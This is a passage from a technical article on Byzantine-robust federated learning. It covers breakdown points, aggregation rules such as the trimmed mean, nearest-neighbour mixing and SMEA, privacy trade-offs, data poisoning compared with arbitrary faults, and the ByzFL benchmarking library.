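| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.25 | 0.235 | 3 | No guarantee |

A variation on the earlier example shows where 2.25 comes from. Suppose that nine of the 17 nodes are honest and hold data that every parameter fits equally well, so their gradients are always zero. Four other nodes send gradients of a loss minimized at θ = 0, and the last four send gradients of a loss minimized at θ = z. One of these groups of four is Byzantine, and the nine zero gradients don't help the server tell which. This is the same tie that makes it impossible to tolerate half the nodes being Byzantine, and the attacker can choose z as far from 0 as it likes.

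Suppose the four honest nodes with a preference have gradient g at some θ and the other nine have gradient zero. The average over all thirteen is 4g/13, and the variance is 36g²/169, which is 2.25 times the square of the average, so this situation is possible once the heterogeneity parameter B² reaches 2.25. For general n and f, the ratio of the variance to the squared average is (n − 2f)/f, and setting it equal to B² gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

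B can be large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives an upper bound of 2(L/μ − 1) for B², where L/μ is the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature. For a ratio of 10, B² could be as high as 18, and the breakdown point would then be one node in twenty.

An experiment by Allouah and colleagues is consistent with the lower breakdown point. They trained a simple linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest nodes, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine nodes that reversed their gradients. All four robust methods failed once more than a quarter of the nodes were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but they could estimate B only roughly, so the experiment does not test the formula precisely.

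### What gradient descent can guarantee

Gaucher and colleagues explain the remaining error by treating the rule's output as an inexact gradient. From the definitions of κ and (G, B)-dissimilarity, its squared error is at most

κG² + κB² · ‖∇Lₕ(θ)‖²

While this is smaller than the squared length of the true gradient, the server still moves in a direction that reduces the loss, provided its steps are small enough. Progress can stop once the two are equal, which happens when

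‖∇Lₕ(θ)‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²)

If κB² is 1 or more, the error may always be as large as the gradient, and there is no guarantee at all.

The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). For a rule that achieves it, the condition κB² < 1 is the same as f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the remaining error has the same factor as the lower bound, so gradient descent would be optimal up to a constant. In the example with nodes at −13, 0 and +13, G² is 36, B is 0 and μ is 1. The lower bound on the error is 2, while the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues prove for such a rule gives at most 8, which is exactly the error that the server cannot avoid in this example.

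Known rules have larger coefficients. With 17 nodes and f = 4, the trimmed mean's proved κ of 3.85 gives a guarantee only for B² below 0.26. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule related to centered clipping with a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f), or 1.6 here, which raises the limit to 0.625. For B² between 0.625 and 2.25, neither this guarantee nor the impossibility result applies.

Closing this gap requires rules with smaller coefficients or proofs that use more than κ. Ruan and colleagues prove that for any κ and B with κB² < 1, some rule with coefficient κ leaves an error of at least the order of κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum.

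### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Another approach is to make the vectors more alike before applying a rule. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with **bucketing**, in which the server shuffles the vectors, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance among honest vectors by s, on average over the shuffles. But one Byzantine vector can corrupt the average of its group, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. With 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and groups of two, up to four of the nine averages are corrupted, which raises the Byzantine share from 24% to as much as 44%.

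Allouah and colleagues introduced **nearest-neighbour mixing** in *Fixing by Mixing* to avoid both the random shuffle and the loss of vectors. It works as follows:

1. For each of the n vectors, the server computes the distance to every other vector.
2. It selects the n − f vectors nearest to that vector, including the vector itself.
3. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
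4. It applies an ordinary aggregation rule to the n new vectors.

Mixing corrects most of the median's error in the earlier example, where one Byzantine node at +1 broke a tie between honest nodes at −1 and +1. With four honest nodes at each value, each +1 becomes the average of five +1s and three −1s, which is 0.25. Each −1 becomes the average of four +1s and four −1s, which is 0. The median of the new values is 0.25, so the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.06.

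The extra computation grows as dn², as it does for Krum. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, mixing lowers Krum's proved coefficient from 6.06 to 0.57 and the median's from 4.08 to 0.41. The formula can give an improvement only when fewer than one node in nine is Byzantine. With 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, it gives 23.8 for Krum, worse than the 8.67 proved without mixing.

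Mixing nevertheless helped in an experiment with these numbers. Allouah and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST for 800 rounds with 13 honest and four Byzantine nodes, a momentum of 0.9 and data that differed strongly between nodes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for two rules under three attacks: "a little is enough", "fall of empires" and sign flipping. Byzantine nodes send a negative multiple of the honest average in "fall of empires" and reverse their own gradients in sign flipping. Plain averaging without Byzantine nodes reached 98.0%.

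| Method | A little is enough | Fall of empires | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 |
| with bucketing | 39.8 | 44.7 | 91.3 |
| with mixing | 81.3 | 75.3 | 86.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
| with bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| with mixing | 79.0 | 79.9 | 84.8 |

Mixing was not always best. The geometric median was more accurate alone than with mixing against "a little is enough", and more accurate with bucketing against sign flipping. But the attack isn't known in advance, so the lowest accuracy in each row matters most, and mixing gave clearly the highest minimum for both rules. It also did so for the two other rules tested. Krum's lowest accuracy was 10% alone, 36% with bucketing and 70% with mixing, and the coordinate-wise median's was 19%, 43% and 75%. Two further attacks did not lower any of these minimums.

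These figures somewhat overstate the performance of every method, because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, averaged over five runs. Results without mixing also varied widely between runs. Under "fall of empires", the standard deviation for the trimmed mean with bucketing was 21 percentage points, against 4 with mixing.

The trimmed mean's improvement is the hardest to explain with the existing theory. Even without mixing, its coefficient κ has the best possible order of magnitude, yet mixing raised its lowest accuracy from 27% to 79%. Since κ describes the worst case over all possible vectors, Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement.

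## How the survey and the later book present the field

By 2023 a newcomer to the field faced dozens of methods, each with its own assumptions, attacks and experiments. *Byzantine Machine Learning* offers three measures that apply to any method, rather than a catalogue of methods. They are how many Byzantine nodes a method tolerates, how much error remains, and how many gradients it needs (its gradient complexity). For instance, large samples and momentum can reduce sampling noise equally well, and only gradient complexity measures how many more gradients the large samples require.

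### Earlier overviews

Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, sort methods by the shape of the network. "Distributed" methods have a central server, while in "decentralized" methods the nodes communicate only with one another. The overview covers both learning and statistical inference, such as deciding which of several hypotheses is true. For training with a server, it gives one general algorithm with a "screening" step, then describes each screening procedure.

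This order suits an engineer who already knows what network they have, but it puts numbers with different meanings side by side. For choosing among Q hypotheses, Yang and colleagues report a critical fraction of (Q − 1)/Q, or three quarters when there are four hypotheses. This is the point at which the server can do no better than guess at random, so it is compatible with the limit of one half for training. If half the nodes are Byzantine and all vote for the same wrong hypothesis, the vote is tied between two of the four. The server can then pick the right one half the time, which is better than a random guess among all four but does not guarantee a correct choice.

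*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), by Bouhata and co-authors, criticizes Yang and colleagues' overview and classifies methods by technique instead. Its main classes are filtering, which covers rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean; coding, which gives several nodes overlapping work so that the server can detect or correct errors; and blockchain, which keeps a shared record of the updates. Readers can learn from this classification what kinds of defence exist, but not how good a particular defence is.

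A third overview, *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), is closer to the 2023 survey. It starts with graph theory and Byzantine consensus, then covers how to formulate the problem, when a solution exists and which algorithms find one. It treats machine learning as a special case of optimization.

### Research directions and the cost of privacy

Pinot and Gupta ended the first part of their October 2023 tutorial with two research directions. One was to understand how differences in the nodes' data affect robust training. The other was to combine robustness with privacy, fairness and the avoidance of bias. Robustness can conflict with fairness because rules that discard unusual vectors can discard those from honest nodes with rare data.

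In the second part, Gupta and Pinot worked through the case of privacy. Keeping raw data on the nodes does not make them private, since a gradient carries information about the examples behind it. The standard remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect what a node sends. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible messages, the node's randomized procedure A must satisfy

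Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵖ · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of p and δ mean stronger privacy. To achieve this, each node shortens any long gradients, averages all the gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate of the average before sending it.

This conflicts with robustness, because a robust rule's error grows with the variance among the honest vectors, and the noise added for privacy increases that variance. More rounds also require more noise, since each round reveals a little more about the same examples. Without momentum, part of the error bound therefore grows with the number of rounds, so training for longer eventually weakens the guarantee.

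Momentum removes this growth. Write v for log(1/δ)/(m²p²), where m is the number of examples at each node. Leaving out a factor for the curvature of the loss, the bound on the error is then of the order of

(1/n + κ) · d · v + κG²/(1 − κB²)

With ten times as many examples per node, v is a hundredth as large. The lower bound for B = 0 is of the order of

d · v/n + (f/n) · v + (f/n) · G²

Even for a rule whose κ is on the order of f/n, the privacy noise that Byzantine nodes exploit contributes d times as much to the first expression as to the second. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of a million.

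The gap comes from summing the variance over all d coordinates, although an attacker can push in only one direction at a time. Allouah and colleagues close it with smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or **SMEA**. For every group of n − f vectors, the server finds the variance in the direction where the group varies most. It then averages the group whose largest variance is smallest. The result matches the lower bound up to constants. But SMEA, like minimum-diameter averaging, is practical only in small systems because there are so many groups to check.

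In *Can Machines Learn Robustly, Privately, and Efficiently?*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) examine the trade-offs of making learning both robust and private, and suggest weaker threat models as a way to reduce them.

### The 2024 book

Springer published Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot's *Robust Machine Learning* (2024), subtitled *Distributed Methods for Safe AI*, in April 2024. It has 170 pages and assumes much less than a research survey does. *Robust Machine Learning* has six chapters:

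1. Context & Motivation
2. Basics of Machine Learning
3. Federated Machine Learning
4. Fundamentals of Robust Machine Learning
5. Optimal Robustness
6. Practical Robustness

The third chapter explains federated learning, in which the nodes keep their own data, and assumes that every node works correctly. The fourth drops that assumption, shows how to make gradient descent withstand a minority of faulty nodes, and analyses the training error.

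A footnote in the fourth chapter also gives an algebraic hint that if q of the n nodes are faulty and q/n is at most c/(2(1 + c)), then q/(n − 2q) is at most c/2. With c = 1, this means that q/(n − 2q), the smallest κ that any rule can have, is at most one half if no more than a quarter of the nodes are faulty.

The word "Byzantine" no longer appears in the title, and the fourth chapter's abstract refers to "adversarial nodes". EPFL's library record still lists "Byzantine Resilience" as a subject, along with "Safe Machine Learning". The new words are easier for outsiders to understand but less exact. "Adversarial" suggests intent, although the book's list of causes includes bugs and hardware failures, and "robust" has several other meanings in machine learning. The topic is the same, and the fourth chapter cites the 2023 survey.

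Springer advertises the book as "the first systematic overview of robust distributed machine learning". This is hard to accept literally, because other overviews appeared in 2019, 2021 and 2022, and the authors' own survey, whose abstract already calls its three pillars a "systematization", also came earlier. The description makes more sense if it means the first textbook.

### Arbitrary faults or poisoned data

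A Byzantine node can send anything and may know everything that the other nodes send, whereas a hospital with mislabelled scans can do neither. Critics of the Byzantine model argue that arbitrary behaviour is largely fictitious and that data poisoning, where a node follows the training procedure correctly but on corrupted data, is the more reasonable threat to assume. If the critics are right, Byzantine defences may give up accuracy or computing time to stop attacks that never happen.

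The survey's three authors answered this together with Sadegh Farhadkhani. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, ask whether a defence against the wider threat does worse against the narrower one. They prove that when f nodes hold poisoned data, no method based on stochastic gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

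(f/n) · G²/μ

They then prove that the trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of this order even when the f nodes are fully Byzantine. The narrower threat is already this harmful because wrong data alone can cause an unavoidable error, as in the earlier example with nodes at −13, 0 and +13.

The number of rounds also matches, up to a factor of L/μ, the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature. When sampling noise dominates, the number of rounds grows in proportion to (1 + f)/n, so with 17 nodes, four poisoned ones make the bound five times larger than with none. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor of L/μ is unavoidable.

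A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the case B = 0, a condition that can fail even for linear regression. For B > 0, poisoned data alone can still lower the breakdown point to 1/(2 + B²), because the attack behind that limit uses only the gradients of an ordinary loss. But there is no proof for this case that known rules do as well against Byzantine nodes as any method can against poisoned data. *A Case for Byzantine Machine Learning*, a short version that the same researchers presented in June 2024, says more cautiously that there are "cases where" Byzantine methods are optimal.

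Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare two ways to corrupt the same share of the data. The error is on the order of 0.1 · G²/μ if 10% of the nodes hold only poisoned data, and on the order of 0.1 · σ²/μ if 10% of the examples on every node are corrupt. Corrupting whole nodes is therefore worse when the data vary more between nodes than within them.

The ordinary average may be good enough against a narrower threat, in which nodes have wrong labels but otherwise correct data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies this case. In models such as softmax regression, a wrong label can change a gradient only by a limited amount, which limits how far a poisoned node can shift the average. The paper proves that when the nodes' data differ enough, the average's error has the best possible order of magnitude. Its experiments also show that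 robust rules do not always beat the average. These findings are compatible with Farhadkhani and colleagues' result, which allows the poisoned data to be anything. An operator who expects only labelling mistakes therefore has a reason to keep the average, but a single hacked node could then ruin the model.

### Poisoning and performance on new data

Farhadkhani and colleagues' result concerns the loss on the training data. For performance on new data, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* shows that Byzantine nodes can do more harm than poisoned ones. The proof uses uniform stability, the most that the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most this amount.

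A small instance of the paper's construction shows the difference. Nine nodes train with SMEA, and three of them are Byzantine. Three honest nodes always send 1 and the other three always send −1, so the correct average is 0. If the Byzantine nodes send 2, the six values with the smallest variance are the three 2s and the three 1s, so the server gets their average, 1.5.

Now suppose one training example on an honest node changes, so that the node sends slightly less than 1. The Byzantine nodes respond by sending a million instead. The server discards those values and gets almost exactly 0. A single example has changed every update from 1.5 to 0, and the difference builds up over the rounds. Poisoned nodes cannot do this, because their data is fixed before training starts and they then have to send real gradients.

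For convex losses, the table gives the order of magnitude of the extra instability that misbehaving nodes cause with SMEA.

| Share of misbehaving nodes | Byzantine | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | At most √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| From one third to a fixed distance below one half | √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| Close to one half | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) | f/(n − f) |

When 1% of the nodes misbehave, the two expressions in the first row are about 0.1 and 0.01. Because 0.1 is only an upper bound, a tenfold difference is possible but not proved. A gap is also possible but unproved in the usual example with 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine. The gap is proved only when at least one third of the nodes are Byzantine, a larger share than many operators would expect.

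The result partly supports the critics, because assuming arbitrary behaviour leads to a more pessimistic guarantee for new data than poisoning alone would justify. It does not show that the defence itself is wasteful, since both columns describe the same rule, which performs better when the attack is weaker.

Researchers are still looking for a model between these two. Malinovskii's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, lists "realistic Byzantine robustness" among its future directions. The thesis also addresses the usual model's assumption that every node reports in every round, which is too optimistic. Suppose the server asks only five of 17 nodes each time and four of the 17 are Byzantine. In about one round in 19, most of the five will be Byzantine, and no aggregation rule alone can help.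 Malinovskii proves that training can still be robust if the server limits how far the gradients may change between rounds.

### ByzFL

Experiments could help settle how much these differences matter, but most researchers have used their own code, attacks and measures. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library meant to make such results comparable. The library contains ten aggregation rules, including MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and SMEA, and four methods that process the vectors before aggregation, including bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. A single configuration file sets the number of nodes, the attacks and how much the nodes' data differ.

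In an example in the paper, three honest nodes send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a Byzantine node sends the negative of their average. The correct answer is (4, 5, 6). Plain averaging gives (2, 2.5, 3) and the trimmed mean gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), so the trimmed mean removes only part of the error.

The library also includes stronger versions of "a little is enough" and "fall of empires". Each tries a range of attack strengths and uses the one that pushes the rule's output furthest from the honest average. This is a harder test than an attack of fixed strength, although the largest error in one round may not do the most harm over a whole training run.

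González and colleagues compare rules by taking each rule's highest accuracy under each attack and reporting the lowest of these figures, as in the earlier comparison of mixing and bucketing. They call the measure "attack-agnostic", but it covers only the attacks that the user has chosen, so a new attack could lower the figure.

González and colleagues say that general tools for federated learning, such as Flower and TensorFlow Federated, have no built-in Byzantine attacks. The closest alternative to their own software is Blades, a 2024 benchmark. In their view, Blades reproduces the experiments in its own paper but is not designed for others to extend, though they are judging a competitor.

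EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without trusted data* makes larger claims. In it, Guerraoui and his team say that one can build trustworthy AI without trusting any individual source of data. Guerraoui also says that ByzFL tests whether a system withstands attacks unknown in advance and then makes it more robust. The theory supports the first claim only if most nodes are honest and their data do not differ too much. A test can show that a system fails against a known attack, but passing it does not prove that the system will withstand an unknown one.

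The EPFL article gives an example in which three sensors report 6, 7 and 9 degrees and a fourth reports −20. The average is 0.5. A trimmed mean drops both the −20 and the honest 9, and gives 6.5, close to the correct 7.3. The article then turns to hospitals, cars and aeroplanes, and Guerraoui suggests that Switzerland could use such software to certify AI systems. He also warns that safety will remain a concern in these critical uses for a long time. The experiments described above are far from such uses, since they involve a few dozen nodes at most and small image datasets.

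It is unclear how actively anyone maintains the ByzFL library. In March 2026, C4DT, EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, listed its own support for the library as inactive and the laboratory's support as unknown.
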